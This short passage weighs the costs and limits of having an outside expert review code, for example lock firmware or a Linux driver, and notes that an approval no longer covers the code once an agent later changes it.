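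Having an expert read the finished code makes the most sense when the program is small and a mistake would have serious consequences. A few hours of an expert's time is reasonable for the firmware of a lock that a company will sell to thousands of people. A hobbyist who wants a blinking status light for their desk may find it cheaper to buy a supported device than to pay for a review.

Maintenance is the weakest point of outside expert review. Someone who already knows a Linux driver can check a typical update for a new kernel in minutes, but a new reviewer would have to learn the driver first. Each change of expert would therefore repeat much of the original work. The approval also applies only to the version that the expert read. If the user later asks an agent to fix a dropped connection, the router will be running code that no expert has seen.
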